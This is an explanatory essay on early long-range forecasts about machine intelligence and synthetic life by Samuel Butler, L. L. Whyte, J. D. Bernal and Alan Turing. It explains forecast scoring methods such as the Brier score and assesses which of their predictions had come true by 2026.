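# Early long-range technology forecasts and the track record of predictions about machine intelligence

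## What long-range forecasts claim and how they are scored

A long-range forecast is a statement about events at least ten years in the future, and its horizon is the time between the forecast and the date it concerns. Writers have made long-range forecasts about machines that might rival or replace human beings since the 1860s. Researchers, companies and governments still make them, now usually as estimates of when machines will be able to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Those estimates can't be tested until their dates arrive, but much of what was forecast a century ago can be tested now because the dates have passed.

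Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, argued that machines were evolving as animals had and would one day hold supremacy over people. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, recounts that he published the argument under the pseudonym Cellarius in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. He returned to the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

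In *Archimedes; or, the future of physics*, the Scottish physicist Lancelot Law Whyte (1927) estimated that building a mammal from the chemical elements would take at least a million years, because he thought no amount of skill could speed up the slow accumulation of heredity.

McCray (2015), in *Worldly Devils*, recalls that the young Irish scientist John Desmond Bernal forecast colonies in space and human brains living on in mechanical bodies, and that London's *Daily Herald* announced the prospect under the headline "No more sex!" In *The World, The Flesh and The Devil*, Bernal (1929) also answered Whyte directly, saying that people would not need to wait for artificial life to evolve because they would improve on it themselves.

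Each of these texts appeared at least 97 years ago, long enough for many of their claims to have come true or failed. Readers can also check the original wording instead of relying on later summaries, since Butler's letter and Bernal's book are online and Project Gutenberg released a free text of Whyte's book in February 2025. Writers of such works seldom expected anyone to check their predictions. Birkenhead (1930), in *The World in 2030*, told his readers that neither he nor they were likely to live to see whether he had been right. Bernal did live to assess some of his own work, in a foreword dated November 1968.

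### Possibility, order and date

A possibility claim is an undated forecast that something can or will be done. Bernal, for example, wrote that leaving the earth must become practicable "sooner or later" and that the rocket looked like the most effective method. In his 1968 foreword, he counted space navigation by rocket as a reality.

An order claim is a forecast that one development must come before another. Bernal expected the first space travellers to explore without landing, because landing requires much finer control of acceleration. Astronauts orbited the Moon in December 1968, seven months before anyone landed on it.

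A dated claim is a forecast that something will happen by a stated time. Whyte expected that in twenty years, by 1947, science would know enough to begin evolving an artificial man and the public would be paying subscriptions to found an institute for the purpose. The institute had not been founded by then.

A forecaster can be right about whether something is possible but wrong about its date or the order of the steps leading to it. Suppose someone in 1929 had predicted that people would land on the Moon by 1975, after building a permanent space station in Earth orbit. The 1969 landing would have confirmed the possibility and the date but not the order, since the first space station, the Soviet Salyut 1, was launched in 1971. If the forecaster had left out the station and predicted a landing by 1950, the forecast would have been right about the possibility but wrong about the date.

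The forms also differ in how they can fail. An undated possibility claim can come true but can hardly ever be proved false, because its author can reply that there is still time. An order claim can be scored as soon as either development arrives, and its author needs no view about speed. Order claims suited Bernal, who held that "we cannot predict the rate of development" even in fields where the direction is fairly clear, but that one advance often presupposes another. Chemical control of life, for instance, would require very advanced chemical apparatus. It is harder to test whether one development must precede another than whether it did. Astronauts orbited the Moon before landing on it, but this doesn't show that the two had to happen in that order.

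A forecaster can predict that an event will happen by a certain year or that it won't happen before then. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published a set of predictions on January 1, 2018 and has reviewed them annually since, marks the first kind "BY" and the second "NET", for "no earlier than". He also uses the label "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. A BY claim fails if the year ends without the event, while a NET claim fails only if the event comes early. A forecaster who sets every NET date far in the future can therefore build a respectable record while saying little about when anything will happen. Whyte's million-year claim is of the NET kind, with the years counted from whenever someone begins the work.

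### Resolution, and how vague claims escape it

Resolution means deciding, by a stated rule, whether a forecast came true. Modern forecasting platforms write the rule before anyone answers. On Metaculus, an online platform, question writers specify which outcomes will count, so that forecasters know what they are predicting. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a similar site, sets the time zone for deadlines, ranks news sources by credibility and allows staff to void a question when the outcome is too uncertain. It also covers obvious errors in official data. A United Nations agency once overstated a figure for Pakistan a thousandfold, and the site's staff had to ask for a correction.

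Careful drafting reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the share of Metaculus questions that are annulled at about 8%. Longer horizons make the problems worse because the world has more time to change in ways the drafters did not foresee. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that depends on reports from a media outlet that later shuts down.

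Old forecasts usually come with no resolution rule, and whether a later reader can supply one depends on the wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected examples where this is easy and examples where it is hard. One forecast from 1972 was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured figure was about 370, so the forecast was about 10 parts per million too high. Another, from 1964, was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Because what became the internet grew steadily, that could be true of quite different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions.

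Bernal's book has an example of the same difficulty. He thought that new materials, built to order molecule by molecule, would bring about "the passing of the age of metals", and that this was "not so very distant". His wording is too vague to settle whether he was wrong. The world now makes more than ten times as much steel as in 1929, so the forecast looks like a plain failure, but a defender could point to plastics and carbon fibre, or say that a century is not so very distant.

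Long-range forecasters have also rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, which makes their judgment hard to score. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, Muehlhauser points out, the verdict depends on whether the forecaster held them with 90% confidence or 50%. It is not even clear that Butler believed his claim. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, he called the theory that machines were about to supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun". Readers can still ask whether events are bearing the theory out, but it is much less certain what the answer would show about Butler's judgment as a forecaster.

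### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one of two common ways to assess forecasts that have probabilities and known outcomes. It measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. Rain came more often when forecasters gave it a higher probability, but they were overconfident. When they put the chance between 80% and 100%, it rained only half the time. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

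The second measure carries Brier's name. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The penalty for a confident miss is therefore 81 times the penalty for a confident hit. Someone who always says 0.9 has to be right 70% of the time just to match someone who always says 0.5.

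A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A careful student who finds the evidence evenly balanced gets the same score as a person who knows nothing about the subject, so the score reveals little about the skill of either. Bernal stated one probability, giving his whole scheme of space colonies and mechanized humans, "or something like it", "about an even chance of occurring". He set no date, so the forecast cannot easily resolve as false, and if it ever resolves as true it will score 0.25.

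Squaring the gap might seem arbitrary, but there is a reason for it. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability q and announces p. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Kolassa notes in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the rule would lose this property if it used the plain gap instead of its square. A forecaster with a private belief of 70% would expect a plain gap of 0.42 by reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 by exaggerating to 1.0. With squares, the honest report has the lower expected score, at 0.21 compared with 0.30.

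Published Brier scores use two scales. Brier added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, such as rain and no rain, which gives a range from 0 to 2. Good Judgment Open still does this. The other scale runs from 0 to 1, and for yes-or-no questions its scores are half as large. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 on the first scale and 0.09 on the second. The word "resolution" also has two meanings. It can mean deciding whether a forecast came true, but Kolassa's tutorial uses it to mean how well a set of forecasts separates likely events from unlikely ones.

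A score also needs many outcomes to be reliable. Bosse and colleagues observe that forecasts of 70% and 60% are hard to tell apart until a large number of questions have resolved. If such events happen 70% of the time, the forecaster who says 70% has an expected advantage of 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Butler, Whyte and Bernal together made far fewer than 340 checkable forecasts.

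### Base rates, reference classes and selection

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. The actual forecasts scored a little under 0.10, so they contained information about particular days.

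The comparison matters most when change is rare. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years on matters such as nuclear proliferation, where the base rate of change is low. A person who always answers "almost certainly not" to such questions will score very well without any insight into world politics.

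Choosing a reference class is easy for rain but far harder for a development that has never happened. Someone estimating the chance of human-level machine intelligence by a given year might look to other technologies that researchers pursued for decades, to earlier predictions about computers, or to inventions that transformed the economy. Each class has its own base rate, so the choice of class largely determines the forecast.

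Judging long-range forecasts by those that survived or became famous can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those cases are not typical of all forecasts. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. Writers who think it feasible list predictions that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list embarrassing failures. Butler's letter may be subject to the same effect, since people who quote it today generally do so because machines have become so capable. They don't count the different predictions in forgotten letters to other newspapers.

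### What "machine intelligence" has meant

Even a forecast with a date and a probability needs an agreed meaning, and the meaning of "machine intelligence" has changed considerably. Butler was thinking of steam engines and watches. He wrote of people giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for the human race, so for him a governor on an engine was already a step toward machine intelligence. Whyte's artificial man was a living organism, grown from chemicals over countless generations, with no machinery in it. Bernal imagined human brains wired to instruments, with synthetic parts gradually replacing brain cells. In 1968 he listed the electronic computer among the triumphs that had come since he wrote. None of the three forecast a programmed computer that thinks, so crediting them with foreseeing modern AI requires an argument by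 analogy.

Computers made the idea of machine intelligence more concrete, but forecasts about it were still imprecise at first. One of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined, from 1964, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine would qualify if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. The forecast came true if chess is enough, since IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, but not if the machine needed general ability.

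Recent forecasters mostly ask about human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines able to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, but the exact wording differs from study to study, which can shift the forecast date. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who draft forecasting questions, lists the related term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) among terms that can have many different meanings. Metaculus asks when developers will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. In 2026 the median answer of about 1,700 forecasters was June 2028, but a machine could meet that question's definition and still be unable to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

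## Samuel Butler on the evolution of machines, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) while farming sheep in New Zealand. In December 1862 he published a dialogue in *The Press* explaining natural selection, the process by which offspring vary slightly, compete to survive and pass on the variations that helped them. Darwin, who did not know who had written it, recommended it to a magazine for giving "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory, in a letter printed in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker in the dialogue says that once a listener accepts competition and variation, "the rest is a mere matter of time and degree". Six months later Butler applied the same reasoning to machines.

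Butler made the case for machine evolution three times. *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared as a letter in The Press in June 1863. He expanded it in 1865 as *The Mechanical Creation*, for a London paper, and again in 1872 as "The Book of the Machines", which fills three chapters of his novel *Erewhon*. The novel's narrator visits a country whose people have destroyed much of their machinery, and he presents these chapters as his translation of the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Butler attributes the treatise to an invented author, but he took many of its words from his 1863 letter.

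### The argument step by step

Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, much as Darwin had traced living things back to a few early forms. In his account, machines evolved through "subservience to the use of man" rather than natural selection, as people kept the useful designs and let the others die out. His example was the watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make them extinct.

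The American botanist Asa Gray had already compared boats to species in 1860, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes as perhaps the first published analogy of this kind. Gray used boats to explain Darwin's theory, whereas Butler wanted to know where machines were heading. The analogy works fairly well because designs do descend with modification, but it breaks down when designers borrow. An engineer can take an engine that pumps water from a mine and put it in a ship, but a horse can't acquire wings from a bird. Borrowing lets machines change faster, so this flaw in the analogy supports Butler's conclusion.

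Butler added that machines were already changing far faster than any living thing ever had. He called this "the most alarming feature in the case", and much of his conclusion depends on it.

Butler answered the objection that machines have no minds by arguing that they might develop them. Anyone who had seen the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have thought consciousness impossible there too. He wrote that "a mollusc has not much consciousness," and that machines could Likewise have little now and more later. He also discussed a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop. If the plant is slightly conscious, he argued, a steam engine may be as well. If it is not, then people must have descended from things with no consciousness, and conscious machines could develop from unconscious ones in the same way.

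This shows that conscious machines can't be ruled out just because present machines lack consciousness, but it gives little reason to expect them. Plants have been evolving for as long as animals have, and most biologists think plants are still not conscious. Butler may not have needed the point, since a machine could regulate itself without feeling anything. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot imagined a future in which unconscious machines had displaced humanity, and Butler thought she had taken the idea from him.

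Butler also answered the objection that machines don't breed. Red clover doesn't breed unaided either, he argued, because it needs the bumblebee, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People do for machines what the bee does for clover. He didn't think it mattered that a thimble-making machine is not itself a thimble. Each part of a steam engine had its own specialized "breeders", he wrote, and the whole engine was more like a city than a single animal. His reply works as long as people want to go on building machines, but it also implies that they could stop.

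Butler's opponents in *Erewhon* say that people must remain in charge because machines exist only while they are useful, and any machine that fails to serve will disappear. Butler replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He thinks people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every machine, tool and piece of clothing, along with the knowledge of how to make more. That shows that people depend on machines, but not that machines control them. People would also starve without wheat, rice and maize, although these crops do not control them.

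Butler's argument from competition is better. Machines can't struggle for existence themselves, so people do it for them. Anyone who neglects to adopt and improve machines falls behind those who do, so each person has a reason to keep machines advancing, even if everyone would prefer them to stop. A whole society could still agree to stop, as the Erewhonians do. After years of arguing over a type of laundry mangle, they settle on destroying every invention of the previous 271 years.

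In 1863 Butler had gone further and called for the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he argued, people were already enslaved. Almost no outcome could count against this theory, since he could treat a society's failure to destroy its machines as proof of enslavement and their destruction as an escape made in time.

### The comparison of rates

In *Erewhon*, Butler used numbers to compare how fast machines and conscious beings had developed. He asked readers to assume that conscious beings had existed for about twenty million years, and then to consider how far machines had advanced in the last thousand, one part in 20,000 of that time. He said the world might well last another twenty million years, and asked what machines would not become in the end.

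Butler said he used the figures only for the sake of argument. Ten years earlier, in his dialogue on Darwin, he had suggested that the differences between the camel and the pig took six hundred million years to arise. Fossils now show that animals with nervous systems lived more than 500 million years ago, so twenty million was far too low. Correcting it makes the development of machines look even faster compared with evolution.

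A more serious problem is that the comparison has no unit. An engine can become a thousand times more powerful without coming any closer to thinking, and Butler admitted that a machine "shows badly in a dilemma". But suppose that animals did take twenty million years to get from the first glimmer of consciousness to the human mind, and that machines can cover the same ground k times as fast. They would then need

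20,000,000 / k years.

The estimate is 100,000 years if machines are 200 times as fast, and 1,000 years if they are 20,000 times as fast. Knowing only that machines are faster therefore leaves the date almost completely uncertain. Butler himself considers a similar range. He asks what machines will be like in twenty thousand years, or a hundred thousand, and elsewhere suggests giving the steam engine half the time that man has had.

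The rate also depends on human effort, which can change. Butler allowed for this by making the steam engine's future conditional on "a continuance of our present infatuation". People might lose interest, run out of money or decide, like the Erewhonians, that the danger is too great. If they did, the fast progress of the past thousand years would be of very little use in predicting the next thousand.

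The effort people put into machines can also grow. Suppose machines would need 100,000 years at the pace of 1872, but the pace doubles every century. The first century brings 100 years' worth of progress at the old pace, the second 200, the third 400, and so on. After ten centuries the total is 102,300, so machines would need only about a thousand years. The starting figure and the doubling are both invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the growth of effort, which Butler had no means of measuring. If people set the pace, a forecast about machines is largely a forecast about how hard people will work on them. Whyte's million-year estimate rests on the opposite assumption about living things.

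### Machines as limbs

Butler also argued against his own theory. In July 1865 he published *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "a drunken night's study") in The Press. He wrote that "a previous correspondent of this paper", in fact Butler himself, was wrong to treat machines as living creatures and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind".

Butler now saw machines as additional human limbs. He argued that people, unlike other animals, can redesign their limbs and use ones that aren't attached to their bodies. A spade lengthens the arm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". In *Erewhon* he gave this argument to a second writer, who calls man a "machinate mammal" and loses the debate.

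If machines are limbs, comparing their rate of progress with ours makes no sense, because every advance in machinery is an advance in human powers. Competition is then between people with more limbs and people with fewer. Butler joked that a man who could afford a steamship ticket was a more highly organized being than one who could not, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. The second writer in *Erewhon* does fear, however, that machines will protect weak people from competition until the human body withers and becomes useless.

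For most of the period since 1872, the two theories have fitted the facts about equally well. The theory that machines are limbs does not fit a machine that does something its owner neither intended nor can prevent, because a limb has no purposes of its own. An umbrella is plainly a limb in Butler's sense, and a phone mostly is. An AI agent that works for hours on a task and chooses its own steps is harder to describe as a limb, even if it does what its owner wanted.

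It is not clear how quickly Butler changed his mind. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he recalled publishing a second letter with the limb theory within days or weeks of the first, and said he had lost his only copy. *Lucubratio Ebria* came out two years after the first letter, so either his memory was wrong or there was another piece. In *Butler and Mesopotamia* (1960), Primrose reports asking *The Press* to look for the second letter. The newspaper pointed to a letter of more than two columns in its issue of 15 September 1863.

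### How seriously Butler meant it

Readers in 1872 disagreed about whether Butler was mocking Darwin, and later critics have not settled the question. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired him, called him "a master of the oblique". Butler gave several explanations over the years that don't quite match.

Samuel Butler disowned the machine theory in a letter to Darwin in May 1872 and said he had put it in the novel to show "what absurd propositions can be defended by a little ingenuity". He explained that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the natural world. He said he had kept quiet about this because the novel already contained as much heresy as it would bear. In the preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, he again denied laughing at Darwin. He also said he was surprised that no reviewer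 had identified the book he was targeting with his example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but he declined to name it.

Butler had a reason to play the theory down to Darwin, whom he admired and did not want to offend. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the diary of Darwin's wife Emma records a visit from Butler eight days after the letter. By 1880 he had turned against Darwin and had much less reason to be tactful, and he gave a more serious account of how he had reached the idea. He had wondered whether a toy mouse could become so complicated, with a suitable response to every emergency, that people would have to call it alive. If people were machines of that sort, he saw no reason why other machines should not become as complicated. He pursued this idea for a while and found "plenty of amusement" in it, but he believed more in the theory of limbs. Even when writing *Erewhon*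 he thought the theory of limbs was better, and he gave it less space partly because the other theory was more entertaining.

The two accounts differ over how much thought Butler put into the joke, but he does not say in either that he expected machines to take over. His reasoning could still be sound, even if he made it up to amuse people. He considered the analogy between machines and organisms its weak point. In the 1863 letter he also regretted knowing too little about natural history or machinery to do the subject justice.

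### What came true by 2026

Butler mostly made claims about what was possible, and he hedged many of his statements with "may" or "probably". The table lists the statements that are definite enough to discuss.

| Statement | Type | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may come to hear for themselves and use speech as intricate as ours (1872) | Possibility | True |
| The piston and cylinder will probably be permanent and may outlast steam (1872) | Possibility | Holding so far, in petrol and diesel engines |
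| The largest machines will probably become much smaller (1872) | Possibility | True of computers, false of ships |
| Watches may make clocks extinct (1863 and 1872) | Possibility | Has not happened |
| Machines may develop their own means of reproduction (1863) | Possibility | Partly true |
| Machines will rule while they still need people to breed and feed them (1863) | Order | Open |
| Machines will hold "the real supremacy over the world" (1863) | Possibility | Open |
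| Machine rule will hardly come within ten thousand years (1872) | Dated | Open |

Butler's best forecast was about speech. He started from railway engines, whose whistles gave warnings that only worked if the driver of another engine heard them, and asked whether machines might one day do the hearing themselves. This was four years before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and people now hold spoken conversations with computers. However, Butler phrased the forecast as a question and did not suggest how it might happen.

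His prediction about size was less accurate. The 1863 letter opens with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world at about 211 metres. The longest container ships today are about 400 metres. His prediction about reproduction is harder to judge. Machines make most of the parts of other machines, and software lays out the chips that later software runs on, but no factory can build another factory without people.

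Butler also wrote in 1863 that more people were becoming slaves to machines every day, and by 1872 he suspected that more people tended machinery than tended other people. If factory work is the measure, the opposite is now true in Britain, where health and social care employ more people than manufacturing does. His claim could still hold if tending machinery includes spending the day in front of a computer.

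Butler's main forecast, machine supremacy, can't be scored because he set no deadline and didn't say what supremacy would consist of. It has not come true in any ordinary sense, since people still own machines, decide what to build and can switch most of them off. But the artist Joost Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, questions the assumption that people rule the planet and stand at the top of the tree of life. If it is unclear whether humans are supreme today, it will be hard to tell when machines have replaced them.

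*Erewhon* has only one passage that resembles a date for the revolution, which it puts beyond "our time" and hardly within "ten thousand years, or ten times that". The treatise's author attributes this view to people who are content to be ruled by machines and says he has nothing in common with them, so it would be unfair to treat it as Butler's own estimate. In any case, the 154 years since the book appeared are too few to test it much.

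### Turing's use of *Erewhon*

The mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 had published a forecast, with a date, about machine conversation, took up Butler's idea the following year on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) asked his audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider the consequences. He argued that the machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so they would soon surpass human abilities. At some stage, he said, people would "have to expect the machines to take control", as described in *Erewhon*. As with Butler, scholars disagree about how far he was joking.

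Turing kept Butler's conclusion but reached it differently. In *Erewhon*, machines improve because people keep selecting better ones, and the change is so gradual that nobody's pride is hurt. Turing's machines improve by thinking and by learning from each other. Once they can do that, human effort no longer limits the pace, so the change is no longer gradual.

Turing also compared how quickly animals and machines might overtake people in another BBC talk that year. He said people don't worry that pigs or rats will overtake them in intelligence because they feel it would take several million years. With machines, if it happened at all, it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium". This added a deadline to Butler's comparison, but since the deadline is conditional, Turing will be wrong only if machines first overtake people after 2951.

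## L. L. Whyte's estimate of how long evolution must take, 1927

In Butler's argument, how fast machines develop depends on the people who build them. Whyte argued that living things take a minimum time to build that no amount of effort or knowledge can shorten. He was 30 when *Archimedes* came out and had studied physics at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. According to Time magazine, he was chairman and managing director of Power Jets, the company that developed Frank Whittle's jet engine, from 1936 to 1941.

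### The infinitely wise physicist

Whyte thought "What is life?" was too abstract, so he asked a more practical question: could an infinitely wise physicist order the right chemicals today and put together a synthetic man tomorrow? Since this physicist knows everything, any delay must come from nature.

The physicist joins his first atoms into molecules in about a thousandth of a second. A simple colloid, a mixture of fine suspended particles like milk, takes him about a second. He then slows down because bigger molecules need longer to settle into place. Eventually he does a hasty calculation and sees that he will never finish building his man.

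The first two columns below give Whyte's calculation. He said his figures were about a thousandth of the time actually taken in the laboratory or in evolution, so the third column multiplies them by 1,000 to show the times he must have started from.

| Stage, starting from the elements | Whyte's minimum time | Implied actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple inorganic compound | 1/1,000 second | 1 second |
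| Simple colloid | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Protein | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| Primitive protoplasm | 1 month | 83 years |
| Simplest single-celled organism | 10 years | 10,000 years |
| Flagellate (a cell that swims with a whip-like tail) | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| Mammal, including humans | 1,000,000 years | 1 billion years |

For the early stages, Whyte cited the time molecules need to arrange themselves. Silver normally forms crystals, but if silver vapour condenses too quickly, the atoms pile up in a disordered mass. For the later stages, he relied on heredity. He thought nobody could assemble a higher organism directly, because the molecular patterns in its body could only build up over countless generations. The physicist would have to make a simple form of life and let it evolve.

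A theory about time lay behind Whyte's estimate. A film of a stone rising looks natural when played backwards, as a stone falling, but a film of tea cooling does not. Most physicists thought that the motion of each molecule in the tea was reversible and that only the statistics of huge numbers of molecules gave the cooling a direction. Whyte suspected that the basic processes inside atoms also run only one way. He wanted laws that included a system's age and described what happens at each age, as when two atoms join or an animal matures.

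Even if Whyte was right about atoms, a one-way process need not take a fixed time. Hot tea always cools towards room temperature, but much faster in a saucer than in a vacuum flask. Most physicists still explain this cooling statistically. Since 1964 they have found small departures from reversibility in the decays of certain particles, but these have nothing to do with how long an organism takes to form.

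### Dividing by a thousand

Whyte put the evolution of mammals at a thousand million years and divided by a thousand to get a million years. He put the evolution of the first mobile cells at a million years or more, which he reduced in the same way to a thousand. He made these reductions because he thought that experimenters waste time adjusting their apparatus and that evolution may have had long periods when little happened. He measured neither effect, and he called the estimate "highly speculative".

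For several rows there was no actual time to divide. Nobody had made a protein in a laboratory by 1927. The chemist Emil Fischer's longest chain of amino acids, made in 1907, had 18 links, while most proteins have hundreds. Nor had anyone made protoplasm, the old name for the living material of a cell, so nobody had observed the 83 years it was supposed to take to form. These rows look like guesses to fill the gap between chemistry and geology. They also don't match Whyte's own story, in which the physicist may have his first speck of protoplasm by the end of the day, whereas the table allows a month.

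The geological figures have changed too. The oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and mammals appeared a little over 200 million years ago. Whyte's rule would now give mammals about 3.3 million years, which is fairly close to his answer. The difference is much larger for the flagellate, if he meant a complex cell with a nucleus. The oldest known fossils of such cells are about 1.7 billion years old, so the rule gives nearly two million years instead of one thousand. On these dates, complex cells appeared more than halfway through the time from early life to mammals, compared with a thousandth of the way through in Whyte's table.

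A more basic problem is that the time something took is not evidence of the least time it could take. If evolution needed T years to produce mammals, and ideal conditions could speed it up d times, the minimum is

T / d.

If T is a billion years, the answer is 10 million years when d is 100 and 1,000 years when d is a million. Whyte's evidence puts no upper limit on d.

In chemistry, d can be enormous. One of the reactions cells use to make the building blocks of RNA would take about 78 million years to get halfway on its own. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, carries it out about 40 times a second, so d is roughly 100 quadrillion. Living cells speed up chemical reactions all the time, contrary to Whyte's claim that nature "has her own rhythm and won't be rushed".

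Whyte's estimates in the top rows of the table were far too long. Chemists have measured bonds forming and breaking in less than a trillionth of a second, more than a billion times faster than Whyte's minimum for a simple compound. A bacterium can add about 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein, so a protein with 300 amino acids takes 15 seconds, compared with Whyte's estimate of an hour. Given only sugar and mineral salts, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can build a complete second cell in about an hour. Whyte could reply that the bacterium inherited the machinery for this from billions of years of ancestors. His estimate for mammals therefore depends on whether anyone can build such machinery without that long evolution.

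### Heredity without ancestors

Whyte correctly wrote that "organic heredity resides in molecular patterns" 26 years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. He was wrong to add that only repeated reproduction could build these patterns up. The pattern is the order of four chemical letters along the DNA molecule, and chemists can assemble the letters in any order.

In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built the entire genome of a bacterium, about 1.08 million letters long, from short pieces of machine-made DNA. They put it into a cell of a related species. The cell began to use the new genome, and its descendants contained the proteins that the genome specified. By 2016 the team had produced a cell with a genome that no parent had ever carried and only 473 genes, fewer than any known natural organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory.

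There are two good objections to treating this as a refutation. The team copied nearly all of the genome's sequence from a natural bacterium, where it had already taken a long time to evolve. They also needed a living cell to put the genome into. By 2025, researchers trying to build a cell entirely from lifeless parts had not made one that could keep growing and dividing. The team's knowledge was also far from infinite, since they did not know what 149 of the 473 genes did and kept them because the cell died or grew badly without them.

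These objections support only a weaker version of Whyte's claim, that people who don't know which sequence they need may have to wait for evolution to find it. Whyte's physicist is infinitely wise, so he already knows the sequence and only has to make it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or 15.5 million pieces of 200 letters each. At four minutes a letter, each piece takes about 13 hours, and he can make all the pieces at once. He must then join them, build an egg cell around them and wait nine months for a baby. No step would take a million years, although nobody can do this today.

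Whyte came close to seeing this when he wrote that a human sperm and egg "carry within them the synthesis of at least a million years". But a sperm and an egg are also physical objects, and someone who knew where every atom belonged could in principle copy them without repeating the long process that produced them. In an answer published two years later, Bernal argued that people could shorten evolution's methods by design.

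It is still unclear how much can be designed without relying on evolution. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used an AI model to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, and sixteen of them worked. The designs differed from any known virus, but the model was trained on natural genomes, and a virus is much simpler than a cell. Evolution can also be quick once a living cell exists. When biologists let a version of the 473-gene cell evolve for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations, it regained the fitness it had lost when its genome was stripped down.

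A simple search under good conditions may not even lead towards mammals. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues gave a virus's RNA everything it needed to be copied and repeatedly selected the molecules that were copied fastest. After 74 rounds the RNA had lost 83% of its length, because shorter molecules take less time to copy. Whyte did not consider that comfortable conditions might make life simpler. He did allow that the struggle for survival might be essential, in which case nations would have to debate the morals of reproducing nature's cruelty in a "World's Evolutionary Zoo".

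Whyte treated his estimate of how long evolution must take as a minimum. Forecasters of machine intelligence still make estimates from evolution, but they usually estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution's search and treat the result as a generous upper limit.

### Atomic theory before 1940

In his last chapter, Whyte offered "definite prophecies" that readers could test. He expected a remarkable simplification of atomic theory before 1940. The proof would be a set of simple relationships among five constants: the charge and mass of the electron (e and m), the mass of the hydrogen nucleus (M), the speed of light (c) and Planck's constant (h), which links the energy of light to its frequency.

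Physicists had not found these relationships by 1940, and they still haven't. In the units of Whyte's day, mass, length and time were enough to express all five constants, which leaves two independent numbers that don't depend on the choice of units. They are

M / m ≈ 1,836.15 and hc / (2πe²) ≈ 137.04.

Physicists measure the proton-to-electron mass ratio and the inverse of the fine-structure constant, and have no accepted way to derive either from theory. The astronomer Arthur Eddington argued in 1929 that the inverse fine-structure constant was exactly 136, then changed his answer to 137 when measurements came out closer to that number. In 1951 Friedrich Lenz pointed out that 6π⁵ is 1,836.12, which is very close to the mass ratio. Most physicists consider this a coincidence, because no theory leads to it.

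Whyte said that such relationships were already known, and that physicists ignored them only because the units on the two sides didn't match. He thought the accepted units for electrical quantities might be wrong, which is why he cared so much about the speed of electrons. Physicists usually calculated that speed from how far electric and magnetic fields bent an electron's path, and Whyte believed nobody had measured it directly. He predicted that direct timing would give a different answer, and that electrons on straight paths might always move at the speed of light.

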